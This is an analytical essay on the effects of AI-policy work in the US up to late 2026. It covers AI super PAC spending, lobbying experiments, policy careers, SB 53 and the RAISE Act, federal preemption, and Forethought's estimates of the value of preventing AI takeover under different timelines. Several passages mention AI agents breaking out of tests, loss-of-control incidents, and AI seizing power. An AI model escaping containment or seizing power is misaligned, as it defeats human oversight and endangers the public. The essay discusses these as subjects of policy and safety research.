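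The most expensive example was in South Carolina, where Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Leading the Future's network and a closely linked group spent more than $4 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, quotes Public First calling the election a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation. But Graham's loss doesn't show that the money was useless or hurt her, because groups that support struggling candidates will often lose even if their help works. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, report that the linked group stepped in during the final weeks as her seat looked increasingly at risk.

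A better test would compare Graham with Republicans in similar states who faced the same swing without such help. If they lost as much support as she did, the money probably had little effect. If they lost more, it may have helped her even though she lost. The swing also makes Public First's wins weaker evidence that its spending worked, since some of the Democrats it backed would have won anyway.

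### Bores, Wiener and the primaries

A swing between parties matters less in a primary, because the candidates usually belong to the same party. The clearest contest between the two AI groups was the June primary for a heavily Democratic House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act, its first target. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. With 85 percent of the votes counted, Lasher had 39.1 percent and Bores had 35 percent.

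A four-point gap is small enough that the money could have made a difference in either direction. Leading the Future's advertising may have lost Bores votes. It may also have won him some by letting him run as the man the AI industry feared, as many observers suggested, according to The Intercept. His supporters outspent the group by nearly two to one, and he still lost. Lasher had the backing of the governor and the retiring congressman, and a super PAC linked to former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. There is no way to separate these causes without a similar race that the AI groups ignored for comparison.

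The race also reduced Leading the Future's funding. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to the group after strong objections from OpenAI employees, NDTV Profit reports. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, later said through a spokesman that he would not give again. The candidate it opposed lost, but the group lost more in future donations than it had spent on the race.

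Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with help from Public First. They might have won without it, since Wiener was already a prominent state senator and Rutinel ran in a very good year for Democrats. Wiener's move also has a downside for people who want strict AI laws, because California's legislature has lost the author of its main AI law and he is now one of 435 members of a House that has passed no comparable law.

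Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina is a better candidate for a seat that money changed. She co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, and a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help her against a challenger from the left. NDTV Profit calls her win narrow. (Miller and colleagues describe the same win as an easy one, which would make the money less important.)

A single donor has much less influence than these groups. Suppose $5 million raises a House candidate's chance of winning by five percentage points. At that rate, a $1,000 donation raises it by 0.001 percentage points, and a winner would still have to persuade the rest of Congress. The same $1,000 would be a larger share of the money in a state legislative primary, and state legislatures are where the American laws on frontier developers have passed so far.

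### How much voters cared about AI

A politician has less reason to fear an AI group's money if voters already demand the opposite policy. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but that doesn't show whether this opinion affected their vote.

Polls differ on how much AI influenced voters. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. HR NEWS reports that in polls from before the election, voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes.

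Both can be true because the questions differ. A voter who calls AI a major factor when asked only about AI can say the same about prices, health care and immigration, and might put AI tenth when asked to rank issues. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so some of the 56 percent may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

Persuading legislators that they could lose the next election over AI takes stronger evidence than either poll provides. It would be most useful to ask people who switched parties why they switched. If voters in both parties worry equally about AI, the issue could matter to most of them and still lead few of them to switch.

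### Whether the threat of spending works

Money could influence legislators without changing the outcome of any election. Kalla and Broockman point out that legislators may want to win over donors who haven't given to them yet, or to stop donors from helping an opponent. They say that research that looks only at money spent is like judging the role of guns in robbery only by the shots fired.

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC that the crypto industry used to punish its critics and reward its allies. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter regulation, says Leading the Future wanted to scare lawmakers away from the subject of AI. *The Flood*, Leicht's commentary on AI politics, reports that this was happening, with congressional leaders encouraging members not to take a stand on AI and some candidates avoiding it altogether.

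If so, the threat of such spending could matter more than the seats it wins. If the $8 million spent against Bores made each of 200 state legislators one percentage point less likely to sponsor an AI bill, there would be two fewer sponsors on average, and election results wouldn't show the loss.

But the evidence for such an effect is thin. It comes mostly from people with a stake in the argument, and it's hard to tell whether a silent legislator is afraid or just uninterested. Some of the candidates Leading the Future favoured also ignored its wishes. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its biggest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. NDTV Profit also quotes Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, who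 expects members of Congress to fear angry voters much more than pro-AI money.

Legislators' fear may be enough to stop a bill even if it isn't enough to pass one. A federal AI law needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, so opponents can block it by keeping 41 senators from supporting it. Threats and access are therefore probably more useful to people who want less AI regulation than to people who want more. Their opponents have the advantage when the industry needs a new law, such as a federal rule that overrides state AI laws (*preemption*).

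Groups that want more regulation can also frighten legislators, including some who mostly agree with them. In 2026 Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have made the strongest state rules for frontier developers federal law and funded the federal centre that tests AI models. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked this preemption of state laws and, according to Leicht, left out the draft's safety rules.

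Leicht liked the draft but thinks it was never likely to pass. He worries more that politicians who care about AI safety but disagree with the main advocacy groups will learn to keep quiet. Since only a few groups can absorb large donations, new money may fund the same strategy and be used to punish the same compromises. He would rather have many groups that can each talk to a different kind of politician.

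There is also a good case for concentration. Opponents of preemption include labour unions, child-safety groups and AI safety groups, and this coalition might break up if its members negotiated separate deals. If its leaders are right that public concern will bring better terms later, attacking an early compromise could lead to a stronger law. Leicht replies that extra money does little for a strategy that is already well funded. So a donor's next $1,000 may achieve more at a small group that can reach undecided Republicans than at a super PAC with $60 million, provided the small group has staff those Republicans trust.

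## Research, advocacy and jobs in policy

A vote or a phone call can affect whether a bill passes, but someone who works on the bill full-time can also affect what it says, such as whether a developer must report every AI agent that breaks out of a test or only one that injures somebody. Few people do this work. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, the former head of the Center for AI Policy, counted the equivalent of about 258 full-time staff at American think tanks and campaign groups that favoured some kind of AI governance.

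A job also differs from a vote because someone else might have taken it if you hadn't. If you turn down a job with a Senate committee, the committee hires the next candidate, whereas nobody casts your vote for you when you stay at home on election day.

### What you add to a job

*Replaceability* is how far someone else would have achieved the same results if you hadn't taken a job. To correct for it, subtract what the next candidate would have achieved in the post, then add what that person achieves elsewhere because you got it:

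**effect of taking the job = your results − next candidate's results in the job + next candidate's results elsewhere**

Suppose you had a policy job in which you could add 5 percentage points to the chance that a bill requires independent audits. The table shows how your effect depends on who would otherwise have had the job.

| Next candidate | Their effect in the job | Their effect elsewhere | Your effect |
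|---|---|---|---|
| Wants audits and is nearly as good as you | +4 | +0.5 | 1.5 points |
| Has no interest in audits | 0 | 0 | 5 points |
| Opposes audits | −3 | −0.5 | 7.5 points |

A difference in aims can therefore matter more than a difference in skill. Most applicants to an AI safety group want roughly what the group wants, so a new employee has to be much better than the next candidate to add much. A legislator's office may choose between someone who knows about AI and someone who has never thought about it. (The legislator still makes the final decision, which limits how far an employee can pursue their own aims.)

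Whether to take the job depends on how your effect there compares with your effect in the best other job you could get. In the first row, a job where you'd add 2 points is better than the one with the committee, even though 5 points looks more impressive.

Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but an employer usually knows how strong the other finalists were, so it is worth asking before you accept an offer.

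### Whether officials act on information

Much policy work is giving information to someone with more power. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues tested whether this changes what governments in Brazil do. They randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described trials in which such letters had raised tax payments, and the mayors took home a short printed summary.

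About 38 percent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32 percent of the municipalities in the comparison group were using reminders, and attending the session had raised the chance of using them by about 10 percentage points. If that estimate is right, about 34 of the roughly 330 municipalities whose mayors came were using reminders because of the session. That is a lot for a few short talks, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points, so the true effect could be tiny.

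In a separate experiment on early childhood programmes, Hjort and colleagues found that about three quarters of officials changed their estimates after seeing research. Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but not enough by the researchers' calculation, which put the right weight for a Colombian study at about 11 times that of a much smaller Jamaican one. Officials gave it less than twice as much.

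The four lobbying experiments in American state legislatures in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) were much less encouraging. The first covered 16 bills on veterans' affairs in a southern state. A disabled veteran who had once interned at the legislature explained some of the bills to legislators in person. An employee of the veterans' caucus gave the same information to other legislators.

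| Who was assigned to explain the bill | Legislators who co-sponsored it |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.3% |
| The veteran | 13.5% |
| The caucus employee | 26.7% |

Much of the employee's large lead over the veteran in persuasiveness was luck, because the employee was disproportionately assigned two popular bills. After adjusting for this, the employee's advantage over no briefing was 4 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily be chance. An experiment with the same employee a year earlier found an increase of about 5 points, which makes a real effect more believable.

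In the other three experiments, professional lobbyists in a northern state emailed some legislators a page of research or economic forecasts about funding for colleges and students, and asked them to support the funding on Twitter. Hardly any legislators did, whether or not they had received the information. In two of these experiments, the comparison group also got an email asking for a tweet, so those two tested the effect of the information rather than the effect of hearing from a lobbyist.

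The experiments also left out party leaders, the people a lobbyist most wants to reach, because one lobbyist insisted on contacting them and the researchers couldn't assign them at random. The bills were also mostly finished, and Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence while a bill's text can still change. They also cite an experiment in which lobbying legislators' staff raised public support for a spending item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staff to dinner instead of meeting them at the capitol.

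Experiments of this kind can show whether one contact changes one official, but not how often a whole campaign wins. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) addresses that second question with a random sample of 98 issues on which people were lobbying in Washington. The researchers conducted more than 300 interviews with people who worked on the issues between 1999 and 2002, according to *Endeavors*, a University of North Carolina magazine. They then followed each issue for four years.

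Sixty percent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. Existing policy was a much bigger obstacle than a rival's budget. People defending existing policy often didn't even need to organise, according to a Cato Institute review of the book.

This doesn't show that lobbyists are useless. If both sides employ equally good people, their efforts may cancel out, and a side without lobbyists might lose. Baumgartner (2008) counted 2,221 important participants on 214 sides, or about ten per side, and 40 percent of them were government officials. Adding one capable person to a team that small could make a noticeable difference, though a big AI bill attracts far more people.

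The results differ largely because the mayors and legislators faced different decisions. A Brazilian mayor can start sending reminder letters without a vote, and the letters are cheap, bring in money and have nobody campaigning against them. An American legislator who endorses a bill has to consider party leaders, voters and donors, and may already have made up their mind. The messengers were also different, since the mayors heard from an organisation they belonged to, while the legislators in the northern state heard from lobbyists for colleges that wanted the funding.

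A ban on large training runs would face the kind of resistance that Baumgartner and colleagues found in Washington. The form developers use to report incidents to California's emergency office is closer to a reminder letter, since a few officials can change it easily and most lobbyists will never read it. Good information probably has more effect on the form than on a ban. Improving the form may matter more than it sounds, because it affects what the state learns about AI accidents.

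### How SB 53 and the RAISE Act were written

Small groups of people did much of the work on the first two state laws for frontier developers. In California, Senator Scott Wiener first tried a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Its three *sponsors* (in California, outside groups that help write a bill and campaign for it) were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security Action California.

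After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and two other academics how the state should handle frontier models. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and at first it covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The experts' final report, published in June, recommended more disclosure and a system for reporting incidents, and Wiener added both to the bill in July.

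Encode and Economic Security Action California sponsored this bill too, along with a new group, the Secure AI Project. Encode had only three full-time employees. In September legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Anthropic then endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it at the end of the month.

In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores, a computer scientist who had worked at Palantir, wrote the RAISE Act, and Andrew Gounardes took it through the state senate. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing most of its text with the text of California's law. After negotiations, she signed it in December on the condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Bores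 and Gounardes kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

These histories show that a few people can determine important details of a law. If someone had got SB 53's narrow definition of a loss of control broadened in 2025, California might have received a report on the Hugging Face attack in 2026. The drafters' wording can also spread, as it did when Hochul used California's law as her model.

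The histories also show that the drafters had little control over the strongest provisions. One governor vetoed the first California bill, and another rewrote New York's. The two laws are also a biased sample because both passed, while many AI bills die in committee, including some whose drafters worked just as hard. And nobody can know what Wiener's office would have written in 2025 without Encode's three employees.

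### Researchers or advocates

Green-Lowe thinks the field has its ratio of researchers to advocates backwards. Of the 258 people he counted, about 202 did research and 56 did advocacy, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He used job titles and biographies on public websites, and left out government employees, most professors and his own staff of ten.

He argues that research helps only if someone uses it. A general paper on AI risk has to inspire a proposal, someone has to turn the proposal into legal text, an advocate has to take the text to an official, and the official has to act on it. If each of those four steps succeeds a third of the time, about one paper in 80 leads to a law. A finished draft bill has only the last two steps left, so it has a one in nine chance of becoming law.

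He also argues that support staff are worth less when there are few people to support. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *A* be the number of advocates, *R* the number of researchers, and *s* a number between 0 and 1 for how much progress depends on advocacy:

**progress = A^s × R^(1 − s)**

If advocacy and research matter equally, *s* is 0.5, and one more advocate adds 3.6 times as much as one more researcher. They would add the same amount if research mattered 3.6 times as much as advocacy. The model assumes that a new advocate is as good as the existing ones, which may be false if the new advocate is a researcher who dislikes the meetings that advocacy requires.

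Green-Lowe's best evidence for a shortage of advocates is that some officials didn't know basic facts, which could have been explained to them without new research. In December 2024 he met people from at least five congressional offices who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. An official in a member's district office later asked him for material explaining what a data centre was.

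He has a stake in the answer because he ran an advocacy group that most of the field's large donors declined to fund. He also kept his list of names private, so outsiders can't easily check the count. The count is probably out of date, because a lot of money has entered AI politics since early 2025, although most of it was spent on elections, which doesn't put more people in legislators' offices.

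One reader objected that the field still lacks good answers, so more advocates might only promote weak policies. Green-Lowe replied, in effect, that even rough proposals are better than almost no rules. This argument is more convincing as a case for audits than for a long pause.

Another worry is that advocates can make a neutral subject partisan. Some people think AI safety groups did this by working with the Biden administration on its 2023 executive order, giving Republicans a reason to oppose whatever the order contained. Green-Lowe agrees that going around Congress was a mistake, and he proposes supporting only bills with sponsors from both parties. He also thought Republican opposition was weak enough to overcome.

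Research can also help persuade officials. The Brazilian mayors changed policy after hearing about trials. A European advocate who shares Green-Lowe's view still shows officials the same study of misbehaving AI agents in every presentation. The California experts' report went almost straight into SB 53, because the governor had asked for the report and a senator had a bill ready.

Green-Lowe's criticism therefore applies best to research that no official is waiting for. He suggests researchers ask themselves which officials they spoke to in the past month and what those officials will do differently as a result. After four weeks of work on a paper, he would have them spend another eight hours getting it to someone who can make a decision. Most researchers could try this without changing jobs.

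### What different posts can decide

*The US AI policy landscape*, a career guide, compares the main places to work on AI policy in the United States. The examples in the table are laws, rules and orders that people in these jobs help shape.

| Post | What it can affect | Main limits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of a congressional committee | The text of bills and which ones advance | Members decide, and few bills pass on their own | The chip ban in the AI Overwatch Act |
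| White House staff | Executive orders, budget proposals and agencies' priorities | Small teams, and many jobs end with the administration | The 2023 order on safety reporting |
| Federal agency staff | Detailed rules, licences and tests of AI models | The president and Congress set their goals | The chip threshold in the rule on remote access |
| State legislative staff | The text of state laws | Governors can veto them, and Congress can override them | Which incidents developers must report |
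| Think tank or advocacy staff | Ideas, evidence and draft text | They have no formal power | Encode's work on SB 53 |

Within Congress, the guide generally recommends working in the Senate rather than the House, for a committee rather than an individual member, and for the majority party rather than the minority. A single senator can delay a bill or demand changes to it, and nearly every bill has to get through a committee. The guide treats these as rules of thumb, because some offices let junior staff write legislation and others don't.

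You can sometimes add more in a less powerful post. White House staff are close to the president, but they compete with many experienced applicants for their jobs and have to carry out the administration's policies even if they disagree. State legislatures have less reach, but they employ fewer technical experts and attract fewer applicants, so the person who would otherwise get the job is more likely to know little about AI. Someone who could get either job might therefore add more in California's legislature than in the White House, provided that Congress doesn't override the state's laws.

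Andrew Selee, a former executive at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that if we judge think tanks by whether governments adopt their policies, "most would probably fail most of the time". Think tank staff often move into government when a new administration needs people, so part of a think tank's influence comes from the officials it trains.

Routes into policy also differ in how long they take. According to the guide, a good congressional employee can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years, and few congressional jobs require an advanced degree. Most people reach the White House only after years of other work. Federal agencies can take months to hire someone, and a security clearance can take more than a year. A PhD often takes six years or longer, so it is a poor way into policy for someone who expects the main decisions about AI within five years.

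The guide still advises beginners not to insist on an AI job. An intern in Congress will probably spend much of the day answering phones, but will also learn how bills move and meet people who later run committees. That knowledge is most valuable after a crisis, when officials want proposals quickly. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In California, Newsom published his recommendations for stricter rules within about four months of the Hugging Face attack. Someone who started looking for a state policy job after that attack might not have had an interview by then.

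## Whether a change would have come anyway, and how long it lasts

A campaigner can get a law passed and still change very little, because legislators might have passed the same law a year later or might repeal it before it does any good. A policy's *counterfactual years* take account of both:

**counterfactual years = years in force with your effort − years in force without it**

Suppose you help a state pass an incident-reporting law in 2027, three years before it would have done so anyway, and the law lasts until 2047 in either case. You have added three years, because the law is in force for 20 years instead of 17. Now suppose nobody else would ever have proposed the law, but a new majority repeals it in 2029, so you have added two years. The law lasts ten times as long in the first case, but your effort adds only one more year than in the second.

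You will rarely know what would have happened without you, so you have to average over the possibilities. If there is an even chance that the 20-year law would have passed three years later without you and an even chance that it would never have passed, you add 11.5 years on average. Ten of those years come from the chance that it would never have passed, so that chance is more important to estimate than the exact length of a delay.

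### What happened after close referendums

People who evaluate campaigns have often assumed that a win brings a policy forward by about five years. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tested how long policy choices last by following more than 800 state policies put to close referendums in the United States since 1900, according to the abstract of his paper reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023).

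Comparing every policy that passed with every policy that failed would be misleading, because popular policies are more likely both to pass and to survive. Freitas-Groff therefore looked only at votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Whether a measure gets 49.5 or 50.5 percent is largely luck, so the narrow winners and narrow losers should be about equally popular. If more of the winners are in force decades later, the vote itself is probably the reason. (The study of NIH grants used the same idea.)

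Passing a referendum raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed within the first few years or decades, and then the gap mostly stopped closing. Even a constant gap of 40 points would mean that, over a century, passing a referendum adds an average of 40 years in force, eight times the usual assumption.

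Freitas-Groff thinks policies last because people stop paying attention to them after the vote. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds about a policy or that policies built up their own support.

But supporters of a defeated measure often try again. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found that American towns where a land-preservation referendum barely failed later held about 0.5 more referendums. This makes any single win less valuable, since a second attempt might have succeeded. Someone who starts a campaign that nobody else would have run adds more. Freitas-Groff puts that effect at about 60 points instead of 40, although the estimate depends on a strong assumption about how later attempts would go.

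AI policies will probably persist less than the ones he studied. He found that policies persisted less when they were likely to attract more interest after the vote, and interest in AI is growing. He also found that bills which failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and AI rules are easy to weaken by changing a fine or a deadline.

A law can also stay in force after it has stopped mattering. For example, better training methods may let developers build equally capable models with too little compute for the state laws to cover them.

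A hundred-year result is therefore of little use for AI. The first few years after a vote are more relevant, and the gap between proposals that passed and those that failed is widest then, because most of the failed ones haven't had time to be revived.

### AI policies that didn't last

Several early AI policies ended much sooner than a typical referendum result:

| Policy | How it ended | How long it lasted |
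|---|---|---|
| President Biden's order on AI, October 2023 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Just under 15 months |
| Colorado's AI Act, May 2024 | The state replaced it in May 2026 | Its main duties never took effect |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | The government announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce it | 4 months |
| Export order on two Claude models, June 2026 | The Commerce Department lifted it | 19 days |

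Three of the four policies were executive decisions, which a president can undo without Congress. The table includes only policies that ended, so it can't show how often AI policies fail to last. It leaves out California's SB 53, for example, which has been in force for nearly a year.

Even a statute can be replaced before its duties take effect, as Colorado's AI act was. The act set duties for companies that build or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending, and the legislature had already postponed them to the end of June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled. The new law relies on notices and, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil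 liberties group, drops many important safety and testing requirements.

The campaign for those requirements added no counterfactual years. But it may still have achieved something, because Colorado might not have the notice rules without the 2024 act. Biden's order also left behind a testing centre, which his administration founded days after the order. It still exists as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and has $15 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

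### Attempts to override state laws

Federal preemption could also end state AI laws, and Republicans in Washington have tried to achieve this several times since 2025. A budget bill that year included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Trump then asked Congress to put preemption in the annual defence bill. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) describes objections from several Republicans, and the House majority leader said the bill wasn't the best place for it.

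On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025), Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, points out that an executive order can't cancel a state law. By May 2026 the task force existed, but the Commerce Department's review of state laws had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override some conflicting state laws, but EPIC says the commission has no such power.

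Political pressure has worked better. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Republican Doug Fiefia's bill on frontier AI developers. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator and plans to bring the bill back. If it passes in 2027, the White House will have delayed it by about a year.

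The most serious attempt in Congress was a bipartisan draft that Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published in June. It would have imposed a three-year freeze, which Congress could renew, on state laws about how developers build AI (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). More than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the freeze, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In July the two representatives introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

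On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a redraft that turns this ceiling into a floor. State laws that protect people more than the federal law would stay in force, and only weaker ones would be overridden. Suppose a federal law that gives developers 15 days to report an incident takes effect in January 2028. A ceiling would end New York's 72-hour deadline after one year, whereas a floor would keep it and apply the 15-day deadline to developers in states that have none.

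Supporters of a single national rule say that big companies can afford to follow dozens of state laws but start-ups can't. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the industry group's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that depends on the group's assumption of faster AI adoption. The start-up argument is reasonable for state AI laws in general but weak for the laws on frontier developers, which mostly don't apply to small companies.

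Opponents reply that a freeze would stop states from responding to new dangers. "Three years is a lifetime in AI", Fiefia said on a panel (Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026)). Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, said in May that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026)). A new state law may therefore help older ones survive.

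As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state laws on frontier developers. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. But according to Lau and colleagues, Trahan was still reworking the bill at the start of December and might go ahead without Obernolte. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

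### When policy windows open

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why a proposal can stall for years and then pass within months. He described three things that mostly develop separately: the problems officials worry about, the proposals specialists have ready, and politics, including elections and the public mood. A *policy window* opens when the three come together. It usually closes soon, because officials think they have dealt with the problem, give up, or turn to something else.

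Official interest in AI safety has risen and fallen quickly. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* contrasts Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 with a later summit in the same series, held in Paris in early 2025 and called the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris meeting that he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. But in May 2026, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears of cyberattacks, the same administration was considering requiring government clearance before developers released some models, which an official compared to the approval of new drugs. Trump signed an order on AI safety and cybersecurity around the start of June, although the White House remained sceptical of strict requirements (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026)).

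The politics changed again in the November election, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress (MPR News, *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress*, 2026). PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) describes their House majority as the largest since 1992. By 1 December they had at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate.

Democratic control of the House makes hearings and investigations much more likely, but not necessarily laws. Hindustan Times' *Democrats win US House control, inch closer to Senate majority* (2026) notes that Trump has promised to use his veto. If everyone votes, overriding it takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Fiefia and Butler both doubted that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year. State laws are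 also better protected, because Republicans can no longer pass preemption without Democratic votes.

State governments may be a better opportunity. Democrats took full control of six more states in November, and a governor is less likely to veto an AI bill from a legislature run by the same party. People who want lighter rules have better chances in the remaining Republican states and with the White House, which has already helped stop one bill in Utah.

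It is hard to tell whether to take a deal now or wait for a better one. Scott Peters, a Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, warned in July that the window for AI policy was closing (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Four months later, his party had won Congress and Trahan was asking for more. Waiting would have looked like a mistake if Republicans had held the House.

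Whittlestone suggests that when officials aren't interested, advocates can make better arguments, find proposals that also serve other goals (such as preparing for cyberattacks), or write policies in advance for the next rise in interest. Writing policies in advance is a reasonable bet. If interest has a 20 percent chance of rising each year, the chance that it rises at least once in three years is about 49 percent. Someone who needs a year to draft a bill and starts only when interest rises will probably miss the opportunity.

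### If powerful AI comes soon

Some people think effort does more good if powerful AI comes soon, because few people are preparing for that and the danger would be greater. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that other considerations matter too. It considers three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. A date's *leverage* is how much good your effort would do if that date turned out to be right.

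With more time, people working on AI safety can raise more money, train more researchers and learn what works. But governments and other funders will also have more time to deal with the problem, which leaves less for any one person to add.

According to the note, preventing AI from seizing power is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Two contributors, Mia and Will, each estimated the chance of a near-best future if AI doesn't take over by multiplying four probabilities: that no tiny group gains nearly all power, that no other catastrophe happens, that enough people in power have good values, and that those people don't make serious mistakes in acting on their values.

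| AI research fully automated by the end of | Mia's estimate | Will's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(Mia's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which doesn't change the order.) The 2027 figures are lower than those for 2035 mainly because of the risk that a few people seize power. The 2045 figures are also lower, mainly because China and other authoritarian governments might have more influence.

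By these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth about 30 to 50 percent more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now may reduce the risk more in the 2027 case, by enough to offset this difference. Donors probably can't, because new organisations need years before they can spend large sums well. For people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, Forethought tentatively favours the later dates.

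These numbers are very uncertain. Mia and Will say they could have put 2027 first if they had used a slightly different model or made their estimates on another day. The note also leaves out how likely each date is, which can change which one comes out ahead. Suppose you could cut the risk of a takeover by two percentage points in the 2027 case and one point in the 2035 case. With Mia's figures, your effort would do about 55 percent more good in the 2027 case. But if you think 2035 is three times as likely as 2027, preparing for 2035 is worth nearly twice as much.

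A simple way to account for a law's timing is to count only the years before the decisive period. The table does this for two state rules and an imaginary treaty, assuming that each one lasts and wouldn't have come about otherwise.

| Rule | Useful years if the date is the end of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 72-hour incident reports, from January 2027 | 1 | 9 | 19 |
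| Illinois's yearly audits, from January 2028 | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| A treaty in force from January 2032 | 0 | 4 | 14 |

Legislators often agree to a later starting date to win over opponents. Delaying New York's rule by a year would remove about a tenth of its useful years in the 2035 case, but all of them in the 2027 case. Someone who expects powerful AI soon therefore has more reason to fight over the starting date than over the size of the fines.

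An early rule can still matter after it ends if other lawmakers copy it. Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California, New York and Illinois later used the same threshold, as did Fiefia's bill and the FRONTIER Act. The order lasted less than 15 months, but its threshold could soon be in a federal statute. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* cites lawyers who thought the June draft drew on the three state laws in other ways. Lawmakers can also copy mistakes, as Illinois did when it largely repeated California's narrow definition of a loss of control.

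Copying is a reason to write rules early, but some rules may be impossible to write well yet. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, argues that useful policy on superintelligence will become possible only after companies have widely deployed human-level AI, when the public cares more and the technology is better understood. This is a more careful version of the 2013 objection that politics would change first. For now, he recommends preparing for job losses, spreading access to AI among countries and helping officials understand it, so that governments can still make sensible decisions then.

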